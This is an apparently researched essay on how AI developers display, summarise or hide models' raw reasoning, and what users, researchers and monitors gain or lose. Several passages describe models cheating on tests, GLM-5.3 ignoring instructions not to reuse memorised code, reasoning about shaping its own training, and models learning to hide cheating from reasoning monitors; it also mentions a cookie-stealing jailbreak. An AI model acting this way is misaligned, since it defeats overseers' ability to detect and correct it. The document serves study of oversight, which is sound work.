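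A company can't assume that people in crisis will stay away from a general-purpose assistant. Anthropic found that people use Claude for work and also ask it about relationships, personal growth and the meaning of existence.

Users of companion chatbots may see a model's raw reasoning by accident. A team building a virtual-character product reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Exposing "Silent Thought" Process in Long Context Conversations* that as conversations neared 150 turns, the model often put its "silent thought" in the reply, before the character's lines. Users who talk for that long probably include those most attached to the character. The team was reporting a technical fault and did not mention anyone being upset by it.

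There is almost no evidence about children. The participants in the experiment by Cox and colleagues had an average age of 45, and none of the case reports identifies the reader as a child. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be at least 18, but anyone can build an application for younger people on an open-weight model and leave the reasoning visible. A child may find it harder than an adult to understand that a harsh sentence is part of a draft.

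This uncertainty is a good reason to hide raw reasoning by default in a service for children or people in crisis. It is a much weaker reason to do so in a programming tool, where the likely harm is irritation. An operator who replaces the reasoning with summaries needs to test the summaries too, since they contained the rudest text Davey found.

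## How display filters work and where they fail

Display filters range from a second model that rewrites the reasoning to a setting that sends an empty field. Developers have published a few tests of whether harmful content gets past their filters, but much less on whether the text readers see is accurate.

### Cutting off a dangerous passage

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the narrowest filter. Anthropic trained a classifier to check the reasoning as the model produced it. When the classifier detected potentially harmful content, the system encrypted the rest of the reasoning, so the user saw the text before that point and then the answer.

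The model could still use the hidden passage in its answer. If the conversation continues, the customer's software has to send the encrypted passage back with the next message so the model has it again. Anthropic still hides passages this way, and warns programmers that discarding the encrypted passage can break a conversation in which Claude uses tools.

Anthropic illustrates the filter with the cookie-stealing jailbreak. The filter cuts off the reasoning just as Claude starts to write the code, so the reader still sees its reasons for helping. The answer then opens with the same words as in the unfiltered version. Anthropic says the filter prevented harm here, but it prints only the first lines of the answer. If the rest of the answer included the code, hiding it in the reasoning didn't protect anyone. This is a concern because Anthropic found that content violating its policies was more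 common in answers than in reasoning.

The classifier also covered only the reasoning section of the response. Some prompts can get a model to write similar reasoning in its answer, and Anthropic tested for harmful content there separately. Because the classifier works live, it has to judge a passage before the model has finished it and can't take back anything the user has already read. Anthropic published no figures for how many dangerous passages the classifier missed or how much harmless reasoning it hid.

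The filter didn't remove false, unfinished or hostile reasoning, and Anthropic didn't intend it to. But unlike a summary, it left the visible reasoning in the model's own words and let readers see that something was missing.

### Summaries by a second model

ChatGPT users saw a summary of o1's reasoning, written by a second model, in place of the original. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained this summariser not to produce disallowed content, such as hate speech or criminal advice. This training did not apply to o1 itself.

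OpenAI tested the summariser by giving o1-preview a standard set of requests for disallowed content. In 0.06% of completions, the summary contained disallowed content but the answer did not. OpenAI also checked whether the summaries improperly reproduced training data and found no instances.

OpenAI treats the 0.06% as cases in which the summariser introduced harmful content. But the summariser may have accurately reported harmful reasoning that came before a refusal. Qwen3-8B produced reasoning like this when it described how to evade drug detection and then refused to help. OpenAI compared the summaries with the answers, not with the reasoning, so its test can't show which happened. The requests were also fairly easy to handle, since 99.5% of o1-preview's own answers to them were safe, compared with 93.4% on a more challenging set.

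The result for the next generation looks worse. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the summariser's output was safe 95% of the time on the standard set. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.06%, because it also counts unsafe summaries of responses whose answers were unsafe. But o3's answers were safe at least 98% of the time in every category. If both results come from the same requests, at least 2% of the summaries contained disallowed content when the answer did not. OpenAI may have changed the requests or the automatic grader between the two tests, and ordinary users rarely make such requests. Still, a summary gives harmful content another place to appear, and in this test it was probably less safe than the answer.

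The fuller display that OpenAI introduced for o3-mini in February 2025 involved more rewriting. In its statement in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, OpenAI says "the model" performs the extra step, which could mean o3-mini itself or a second model. Someone reading in Polish may see text that this step has cut, simplified and translated. Each of these changes can introduce errors, and a test for disallowed content would miss most of them.

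OpenAI also tried to stop people from getting around the filter. It threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

Anthropic filtered much less reasoning at first. When it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise only the longer reasoning. About 5% of the reasoning was long enough to be summarised, and users saw the rest in full. Developers could opt in to a "Developer Mode" to see all of it unsummarised.

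This rule depended on length, not content, so it was poorly suited to protecting readers. The reasoning in the invented bathroom case would probably have been short enough to appear in full, including the jibe about the bottle, while the rule would have replaced a long, polite proof with a summary. It may have caught some outbursts of frustration, but only because they tend to come in long tasks that go badly.

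### What summaries get wrong

Outsiders can rarely compare a summary with the reasoning behind it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares 18 such pairs from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers used language models to look for discrepancies and also read every pair themselves.

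One summary presented a guess as a fact. Opus 4.8 was working on a problem about the area of a region, and its reasoning began with a half-remembered value followed by a question mark. It then dropped this value and calculated the area correctly. The summary gave the half-remembered value without the question mark and the correct value two sentences later, so it contradicted itself, although the reasoning did not. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were more likely to reject a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. An equally careful reader of this summary would doubt a correct answer because of a fault the summariser introduced.

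In another case, Opus 4.8 gave its answer immediately and then wrote "Let me verify by computing". The summary changed this to "Let me set up coordinates". The researchers object that this makes a check look like an independent derivation. They are right about the wording, but the summary also opened with the answer, so an attentive reader could still tell that the calculation came after it.

The most serious failure came from GPT-5.6 Sol's summariser. The model had to find a probability, and in its reasoning it counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and reduced the fraction to 128/693. The summary contains no mathematics and covers only the end of the reasoning, where the model was deciding how to format its answer. It closes with "Let's dive into this task!", so a reader would think the model was just starting, when it had already solved the problem.

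The summary also differs from the reasoning in tone. The model's own notes at this point are terse, such as "Need step by step", while the summary calls the step-by-step approach "a great way to clarify things". A summariser can therefore add a personality that the reasoning lacks, which makes it more plausible that Google's summariser added the rude remarks users saw in Gemini's summaries.

The researchers think these faults are to be expected when a weaker model summarises a stronger one's work. Timing may also contribute. Claude's summaries can appear while the model is still reasoning, so the summariser may report an idea that the model later withdraws. A better summariser would not fully solve this problem unless it waited for the reasoning to end, which would delay the display.

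Three examples, all from competition mathematics, can't show how often summaries go wrong. In the same comparison, Opus 4.8 stated the answer before deriving it in 9 of the 18 cases, and the researchers found that the summary made this clear in 8 of them. The summaries therefore usually kept a slightly unflattering detail. But competition problems are a poor test of whether summaries preserve doubts, which matter more in medical or legal advice. The only other direct example is from Palod and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini removed repeated expressions of doubt about a correct solution from R1's reasoning.

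Sometimes the summary is missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights with three prompt settings. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases, even though the models used between about 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens. A user might take an empty summary to mean that the model hadn't reasoned. The researchers chose not to evaluate the other summaries because they considered them "possibly unfaithful".

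Developers could measure these faults far more easily than outsiders can, since they have both the raw reasoning and the summary. They could take a sample of reasoning from ordinary use, mark each doubt, correction and unresolved choice, and count how many appear in the summary. OpenAI's two tests covered only forbidden content and copied training data. Anthropic tells programmers that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's reasoning, but its guide includes no figure to support this.

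### Leaving the reasoning out

Anthropic's current default leaves the text field of Claude's reasoning block empty and puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning next to it. The customer's software sends this copy back as the conversation continues, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for the model, so Claude can keep using reasoning that neither the programmer nor the user can read. The servers ignore anything a programmer types into the empty text field.

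This default slightly predates the Claude 5 models and also applies to Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, whose release Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered on 16 April. In a little over a year, Anthropic went from showing almost all of its models' reasoning to showing none unless a programmer requests it.

| Models | Reasoning that customers receive |
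|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Raw text, with dangerous passages encrypted |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Raw text in about 95% of cases and a summary of the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, under the current guide | A summary, with more detail in the first few lines |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (April 2026), and later models | Nothing by default, or a summary on request |

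It is unclear when Anthropic stopped showing short reasoning in full. Its current guide describes all the visible text as a summary, and its instructions for older models do the same. Anthropic may have started summarising short reasoning too, or the guide may leave out an exception that still applies to some older models. In the second case, users of those models can't be sure whether they are seeing Claude's own words or a paraphrase.

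Anthropic says the main benefit of omitting the reasoning is speed, since the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. Programmers can get summaries back by changing one setting, so the default is not a judgement that readers need protection. But an application that relied on the old default will show a blank panel after it switches to a newer model.

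Omitting the reasoning avoids the risk of misquoting the model or adding an insult, but it hides sound reasoning along with bad, and users may not know why they see nothing. Programmers can tell an omitted block from one that Anthropic encrypted for safety because the two have different labels, but both may look like empty space to the person using the application.

Anthropic is testing a compromise for applications in which Claude uses software tools on long tasks: showing short progress updates and hiding the reasoning. Before using a tool, some models can write a note on what they just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, Claude has found that a program never refreshes an expired login token, and is about to edit the file responsible. Such a note is probably more useful than raw reasoning to someone who only wants to know how the task is going.

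But the model writes these notes for the person watching, so they are closer to an answer than to reasoning. Users also see a shortened version of each note, usually a sentence or two. If a programmer also requests summaries of the reasoning, nothing distinguishes them from the notes, and a reader could mistake a note for a record of the model's thinking. Models also write fewer notes during long series of tool calls, when a person supervising the work may need them most.

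### Separate channels in gpt-oss

Other people run the gpt-oss models, so OpenAI trained the models to label their output instead of filtering it. Raw reasoning goes into an "analysis" channel, which OpenAI advises operators not to show users, and the answer goes into a "final" channel. A third channel, "commentary", can contain requests to software tools.

An operator's software has to hide the reasoning from the user while still giving it to the model. The model may call a tool partway through its reasoning, and it needs the earlier text when the result comes back. OpenAI therefore tells operators to keep the analysis messages, which contain the reasoning, until the model has given its final answer, and to drop them on the next turn.

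OpenAI recommends that one common type of interface return the raw reasoning unless the programmer asks to exclude it, which is the reverse of Anthropic's default. A careless programmer will probably show users too little when building on Claude, but may show them everything when building on gpt-oss. OpenAI's other interface has separate fields for a summary and the raw reasoning, but the operator has to produce the summary.

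A channel is only a label, so it doesn't make the text safer or more accurate. Filtering also depends on the model putting each kind of text in the right channel. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead put "silent thought" in its replies during very long conversations with a virtual character. Anthropic warns of a related fault in Claude Opus 5, which can occasionally write tool calls or internal tags in its visible answer when its reasoning is switched off. Operators who want to hide reasoning from users therefore need to check the answers as well.

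### What developers show at the end of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now both hide the raw reasoning of the models they run themselves and show a summary only on request. The main difference is that OpenAI gives operators of its open-weight gpt-oss models the raw text, while Claude has no open-weight version.

Google's current practice is less certain. In February 2026 it still said that Gemini users normally see summaries, but that was before Gemini 4, and the display may have changed. It is also unclear what xAI shows users of its latest Grok models.

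DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, showed R1's full reasoning in its own app in early 2025. It is unclear whether its app and those of its competitors still do. People who run the models themselves can read the reasoning regardless of what the apps show.

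## What users lose when raw reasoning is withheld

Until May 2025, users of AI Studio, Google's website for programmers to try out its models, could read the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google then replaced it with summaries, without advance notice. Many people who had relied on the full text publicly described what they could no longer do. Their complaints are the most detailed evidence of what raw reasoning is worth to users of a deployed product.

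### Google's change to Gemini

Google had removed raw reasoning from Gemini's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, some months earlier. Programmers who used the API therefore gained a summary, while those in AI Studio lost the full text and got a summary instead. In Google's announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, two executives wrote that the summaries organised the model's raw thoughts under headings, with key details and notes on its use of software tools. They said this would make Gemini easier to understand and debug.

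Users on Google's forum disagreed. The post that opened the thread *Massive Regression* drew 107 likes, and one reply said the new summaries amounted to "I am thinking…". Another user said that in Chinese conversations the reasoning often disappeared entirely. A third said the summaries were often "just plain wrong". This user could no longer see the raw text, so they probably inferred this from answers that didn't fit the summaries.

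Some users thought that the summaries had made Gemini's answers worse. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied to the complaints in *Massive Regression* that the change was "purely cosmetic", because Gemini still used its full reasoning and the summary came afterwards. He was probably right that the summaries didn't directly make the answers worse. Google had also released a new version of the model that month, and Kilpatrick acknowledged many reports that it did worse on some tasks, which could explain the drop in quality. But the summaries can still affect results indirectly, if programmers write worse prompts because they can't see how the model interprets them.

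Kilpatrick also said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, Google's consumer product. He gave no figure, but the claim is believable. It is a weaker argument for removing the text than it seems, because people who never open the reasoning can't be misled or insulted by it. Several users asked instead for a setting to choose the full text, a summary or nothing.

Kilpatrick largely accepted the argument for showing raw reasoning to programmers. He agreed that some uses require it, called its return to AI Studio "something we can explore", and said it might become a critical requirement as models do more work before answering. A second product manager promised better summaries and earlier notice of changes. Neither mentioned copying by competitors, which several users suspected was the real reason for withholding the reasoning. Nine months later, Gemini users still normally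 saw summaries rather than raw reasoning.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The most specific complaints were about fixing prompts. Suppose a programmer asks a model to total a shop's refunds for "last month", and the model takes this to mean the last 30 days. The total looks plausible, but the raw reasoning includes a line about counting back 30 days, so a programmer who reads it can add the exact dates to the prompt and run it again. A summary that mentioned only "calculating the refunds" would be accurate but wouldn't show the programmer what to fix.

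In *Massive Regression*, one user reported that the reasoning had often shown that the model had misunderstood a question or failed to process a document, even when the final answer was written as though the model had read the document. Another said that the reasoning "extremely often" exposed wrong assumptions, including some caused by the user forgetting to supply something important. This user could previously spot the problem within seconds, but now had to wait up to five minutes for the answer.

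Willison had made a similar objection in 2024, when OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model. Willison wrote that, for someone who builds software on language models, being unable to see key details of how the model had evaluated a complex prompt was a big step backwards.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the experiment on false trust described earlier, doubts that users can learn much from the raw text. He told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of it, and that DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He and his colleagues also point to experiments in which models trained on false reasoning and correct results solved problems as well as models trained on good reasoning, so the text may look like reasoning without functioning as it.

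This is a strong objection to treating raw reasoning as an explanation of the answer, but a weaker one to using it to fix errors, because even an unreliable clue can be useful if a programmer can test it quickly. If the model's reading of "last month" wasn't the cause of the error, adding the dates won't fix the total, and the programmer will have lost a few minutes.

However, a trace with no visible mistake doesn't prove that the prompt is sound, because reasoning can omit a factor that changed the answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. One user wanted the raw text to check that Gemini was following custom instructions in every response. Raw reasoning can reveal some failures, but it can't confirm that there were none.

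Nobody in the dispute measured how much time or accuracy programmers lost. People who were content with the summaries had little reason to join a thread of complaints, and some of the anger was about the new model. Still, the accounts are specific and describe much the same use, so the loss was very likely real. Google could have measured it by giving some programmers raw reasoning and others summaries, then counting how many attempts each group needed to get a prompt working.

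Customers also lost a way to check their bills, which still cover the full reasoning. Anthropic tells customers that the number of tokens billed won't match the number they see. Customers who can't see the raw text have to trust the company's count, which they could otherwise check, at least roughly, by counting the tokens themselves.

### What ordinary readers lose

Some users in the forum thread said they had learned from the reasoning while the model wrote code, or had found it more helpful than the answer when they wanted ideas. Others valued its candour. One gave, as a typical example, a passage in which Gemini concludes that the user is clearly wrong but that it would be better to stay positive and praise them. A user who saw only the answer would miss the important fact that Gemini had judged them wrong.

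This is probably the best argument for showing raw reasoning to the general public. But the fault is in the answer, and a model that disagreed politely would help everyone, including the majority who never open the reasoning. In experiments, visible reasoning has raised people's trust more consistently than it has improved their judgement, so the average reader probably loses little when a company withholds it.

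### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

A few users who read a model's reasoning can discover something that matters to everyone else. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) quotes a screenshot in which Grok's displayed reasoning includes the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The Associated Press also reported the behaviour, in a story The Star published as *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

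Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for an account and reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt. Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed steps included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of his posts on X. Grok then answered "Israel".

Grok didn't do this every time. When another user asked the same question, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. The problem seemed to arise when someone asked for Grok's own opinion. These few runs can't show how often it happened or whether Musk's posts changed the answer.

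Willison also obtained Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and found no mention of Musk. His best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. The company added an instruction that Grok's responses must come from its own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

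The case is good evidence that users should see something of how a model reached its answer, but weaker evidence that they should see all of its raw reasoning. Grok's display consisted of short headings and bullet points, so it may have been an edited version of that reasoning. The most convincing part was the list of searches, because it records what the system did, whether or not the model described its motives faithfully. A summary that listed every search would have revealed as much. But the company decides what a summary includes, and it could truthfully have written that Grok "looked for relevant views", which would have hidden the discovery.

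xAI said that it had "spotted" the problem itself. It could easily have searched its own records for Musk's name, but it would first have had to think of doing so, and it had released the model with the behaviour in place. Publicity also gave it a reason to act quickly.

### What researchers found in open-weight models

Researchers have used visible reasoning to study political censorship. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. They asked DeepSeek's R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one. They split each topic into keywords and compared how many appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

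relevance = (topic keywords in the answer ÷ topic keywords in the reasoning) × 100

If the reasoning contains four keywords and the answer contains only one of them, the score is 25. Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. Another 72, about 11% of the total, scored zero, meaning the reasoning contained at least one keyword but the answer contained none of them. Topics about law enforcement, politics and history were among those most often affected. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, scored zero.

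A user might notice from the answer alone that a model had ignored the question. The raw reasoning adds evidence that the model recognised the topic and did not simply misunderstand the question. A company that keeps a subject out of its model's answers would presumably also keep it out of summaries of the model's reasoning.

The measure is crude, because an answer can discuss a subject in different words and still score zero. The comparison group was also small, with only 20 ordinary topics. If R1 dropped the keywords for 11% of ordinary topics as well, a sample of that size would contain no such case about one time in ten. However, answers on sensitive topics also tended to keep fewer keywords in general. Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own API, so they couldn't tell whether the model's training or a filter on the service had removed the material. Other researchers can investigate this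 by running R1 on their own computers.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a more recent finding about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. While reviewing records of routine tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about its own training. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future models. The tests didn't mention training, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

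In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They describe the behaviour as occasional and don't show that it has caused any harm. But a model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behave well during training so that training doesn't change those goals, and pursue them later. During training it would act like a model with good goals, so its reasoning may be the only readable sign of the difference. A summary of that reasoning might well leave out a passing thought about training when the task was about something else.

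Reading a model's reasoning can also show that it is less capable than its results suggest. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model had used code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, Irregular told it not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did. Someone who saw only the number of correct answers would overrate the model's ability to find new flaws. However, Irregular reviewed full transcripts, so some of this evidence came from the model's actions and output.

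### Access on request

Companies could reduce these losses by giving raw reasoning to people who request it for a good reason. Davies and Bearman want this for evaluators, governments and researchers, and the essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* would also include businesses that use AI in critical work.

Customers have had limited access to raw reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic referred customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning to its sales team, and AWS similarly referred customers to its own staff. The section on summaries in Anthropic's current guide no longer mentions this option. A sales team also has a reason to favour large customers over students or critics.

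In *Massive Regression*, Gemini users suggested giving raw reasoning to programmers but not competitors by showing it only on Google's own websites, limiting requests per day, or asking programmers for identification. Limits alone probably wouldn't stop a determined copier, because the copying campaigns that Anthropic uncovered averaged only about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Identity checks would be harder to evade, and most professional programmers could pass them.

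Independent evaluators already get some access to raw reasoning. OpenAI gave METR (2026) GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement for a June 2026 evaluation. METR tries to estimate the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure reliable. A customer who saw only the higher figure would be badly misled about the model.

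The agreement also shows the weakness of such access. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A better agreement would let the company remove trade secrets but not findings about safety.

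Even generous access on request would miss some discoveries. The people who noticed Grok's searches didn't have to explain in advance what they hoped to find, and Højmark and Newman came across GLM-5.3's thoughts about training while looking at something else. An application process suits programmers with a known problem and researchers with a planned study, but accidental discoveries depend on many people looking at many different conversations.

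### What a company's own monitoring can replace

A company can have software read far more reasoning than its users would. If few people open the reasoning, automated monitoring is likely to catch more cheating and sabotage than they do. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had done so. For this kind of detection, the public loses little when a company hides the reasoning, as long as the company looks for problems and acts on them.

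Monitoring is much less useful for repairing prompts, because only the programmer knows that "last month" meant the calendar month. The company could make up for part of the loss by training models to state their assumptions in the answer or to ask when a request is unclear. But a model that writes as though it had read a document is unlikely to state that it hadn't read it.

A company also can't replace outside scrutiny when a finding would embarrass it, because even if its own monitor detected the behaviour, outsiders would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them. xAI had an obvious interest in avoiding a story about its owner's opinions, and DeepSeek has to satisfy the Chinese authorities. Højmark and Newman therefore urge developers who find reasoning like GLM-5.3's during training to make it public.

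Some companies publish awkward findings. OpenAI has released examples of its models reasoning about the test they are taking and how it might be scored. It admitted that in some scenarios this reasoning had become so elaborate that its own researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter OpenAI, but readers see only the examples OpenAI selected.

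Outsiders also need more than a finished model's reasoning to know how training affected it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI refrained from training against the model's chain of thought. If later models seem better behaved, METR would worry that they had only learned to evade detection. It says a normal pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

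## Training experiments: does pressure reach the reasoning?

In 2024, OpenAI argued for hiding raw reasoning from users because it wanted to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. This argument is missing a step, since a company can show users all of the reasoning without training the model on their reactions.

In a 2026 podcast interview, printed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that if showing the reasoning became normal, "eventually you would have to train it", for the same reasons that companies train any model they ship to be helpful and harmless. Pachocki and the objection may both be right, because the objection is about what a company could do, and he was predicting what companies would do once the reasoning was part of the product.

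In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) says that this worry was the main reason for hiding o1-preview's reasoning and that preventing copying was secondary. In the interview, Pachocki conceded that copying had also been "a big factor". OpenAI's product chief cited only copying in 2025, so the company's leaders may have supported the decision for different reasons.

### What the reward acts on

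The formula behind reinforcement learning shows where display could matter. For a prompt x, the model writes reasoning z with probability p(z|x), then an answer y with probability p(y|x,z). A grader gives the answer a reward R(y), and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average reward:

J = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) · R(y)

The sum runs over every possible pair of reasoning and answer. To improve the model, the developer needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise J fastest. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and the log of a product is a sum of logs, so

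∇J = E[ R(y) · ( ∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y|x,z) ) ]

where E is the average over responses the model actually writes. In practice, the model writes a batch of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

The reward multiplies both terms in the brackets, so training changes the reasoning even if the grader never reads it. But training favours one piece of reasoning over another only because of the answers they lead to. If rude and polite reasoning lead to equally good answers, the formula does not directly favour either.

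The formula doesn't include a display filter, so adding or removing one has no effect on training. The objection to OpenAI's argument is therefore correct, at least mathematically.

If users see the reasoning and the company uses their ratings as the reward, the reward becomes R(z, y), which depends on the reasoning z as well as the answer y. Two responses with identical answers can then earn different rewards.

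Suppose a model reasons frankly half the time and blandly half the time, and the answers are equally good. Users approve of both kinds equally often when the reasoning is hidden, but when it is shown, they approve of 60% of the frank responses and 70% of the bland ones. In a simple form of training, the company keeps the approved responses and teaches the model to imitate them. Out of 100 responses of each kind, it keeps 60 frank and 70 bland ones, so the frank share falls from 50% to 46%. Each further round multiplies the odds of frank reasoning by 6/7. The frank share is about 18% after ten rounds and about 4% after twenty.

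Nobody in this example decided to make the reasoning bland, and testing the answers would reveal no problem. If frank reasoning improved the answers enough to make up for the ten points of lost approval, the share of frank reasoning would stay the same. This kind of pressure therefore has the most effect when the wording of the reasoning makes little difference to the answer.

A smaller gap in approval mostly delays the result. If users approved of 64.5% of the frank responses and 65.5% of the bland ones, the frank share would still fall to about 18%, but it would take about a hundred rounds. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that real training works similarly, so that pressure a ten-thousandth as strong needs about ten thousand times as many examples to have the same effect. Redwood says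 it knows of no strong evidence against this. The assumption matters because large companies train on an enormous scale. Redwood thinks it plausible that 0.015% of the reinforcement learning behind one recent OpenAI model would exceed the amount used in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

Summaries weaken the pressure from ratings but don't necessarily remove it. Users can't mark the model down for insults that the summariser deletes, but if they dislike doubt and the summary reports the model's doubts, their ratings will still discourage doubt in the reasoning. To protect the reasoning completely from this pressure, a summary would have to contain no information about it.

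### Routes from display to training

Training pressure reaches the reasoning most directly when a developer adds a grader that reads it. A developer can do this deliberately or by mistake, and companies have done it by mistake. Showing users the reasoning doesn't cause developers to do this, but it adds the reputational motive that Korbak and colleagues warned of.

Ratings can affect the reasoning less visibly, through an automated grader built from them, even if the grader sees only answers. If people gave low ratings to responses with rude reasoning, and the answers in those responses tended to be blunt, the grader may learn to penalise bluntness. Training then discourages reasoning that leads to blunt answers. A company could avoid most of this by using only ratings from people who hadn't opened the reasoning.

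Pachocki seems to expect the pressure to come through complaints, since a developer can respond to them with more training instead of a filter. Anthropic says it did not polish the visible reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI says the same of gpt-oss, but DeepSeek trained R1 to stop mixing languages in its reasoning. None of these companies relied on visible reasoning for long enough to test a prediction about what would "eventually" happen.

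Finally, users can post reasoning online, where developers collect text to train later models. This route involves no reward, because the later model learns to imitate the text. It may also learn that people read a model's reasoning and react to it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a forum post about GPT-6 Astra, notes that training data may now contain many examples of laboratories monitoring reasoning. It suggests that this could be making models harder to monitor, but doesn't test the idea. A company can't keep such text out of training data just by hiding its own models' reasoning, because the reasoning of open-weight models and the research on monitoring are already public.

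Companies also train models on the outputs of their own earlier models. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes does this, and a new model could inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Hiding the reasoning from users does not change this risk.

Even careful monitoring can exert some pressure on the reasoning. Suppose developers use a monitor to find and repair training tasks on which the model cheats. They will repair the tasks where the model writes that it is cheating and miss the ones where it cheats without mentioning it. Over many training runs, the model will then earn rewards more often for cheating it doesn't mention. Korbak and colleagues suggest this could happen but don't show that it has.

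### Penalising the reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning learned to hide the cheating from the monitor. Researchers call such reasoning obfuscated.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. A model earns 1 point for passing a set of software tests, which it can do 30% of the time by working honestly and every time by cheating. The developer deducts 0.9 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Working honestly earns 0.3 points on average, cheating openly earns 0.1, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The penalty makes open cheating worse than honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most. A larger deduction wouldn't help, because the monitor can't penalise cheating it doesn't detect.

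This doesn't prove that all pressure on reasoning is harmful. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some training of the reasoning could make models substantially safer. They warn that committing unconditionally to leave the reasoning alone could rule out such methods. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour.

OpenAI's solution is to grade only the output and filter the reasoning before displaying it. This works only if grading the answers during training has little effect on the reasoning.

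### Spillover in a small model

Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The model earned a point for each puzzle it answered correctly, minus a penalty for something it wrote in its output. They never penalised the reasoning.

In one puzzle, the model learned which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would set it off. It lost points each time it used the word "detector" in its answer, up to a limit. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared.

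In a second task, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had secretly changed the answer stored in the program, so the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer in the code or by changing the program. In some runs they penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer. In others, GPT-4.1-mini read the model's explanation of what it was doing and penalised any mention of reading the code.

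The phrase "ground truth" almost disappeared from the reasoning, and the model succeeded as often as before. This is weaker evidence of obfuscation than it sounds, because the model typically wrote "answer" instead, as the researchers reported in the discussion under *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. In their example, the model reasons that the checker expects the answer 22. A filter that searches for "ground truth" would miss this, but a person or a language model could still tell where the number came from.

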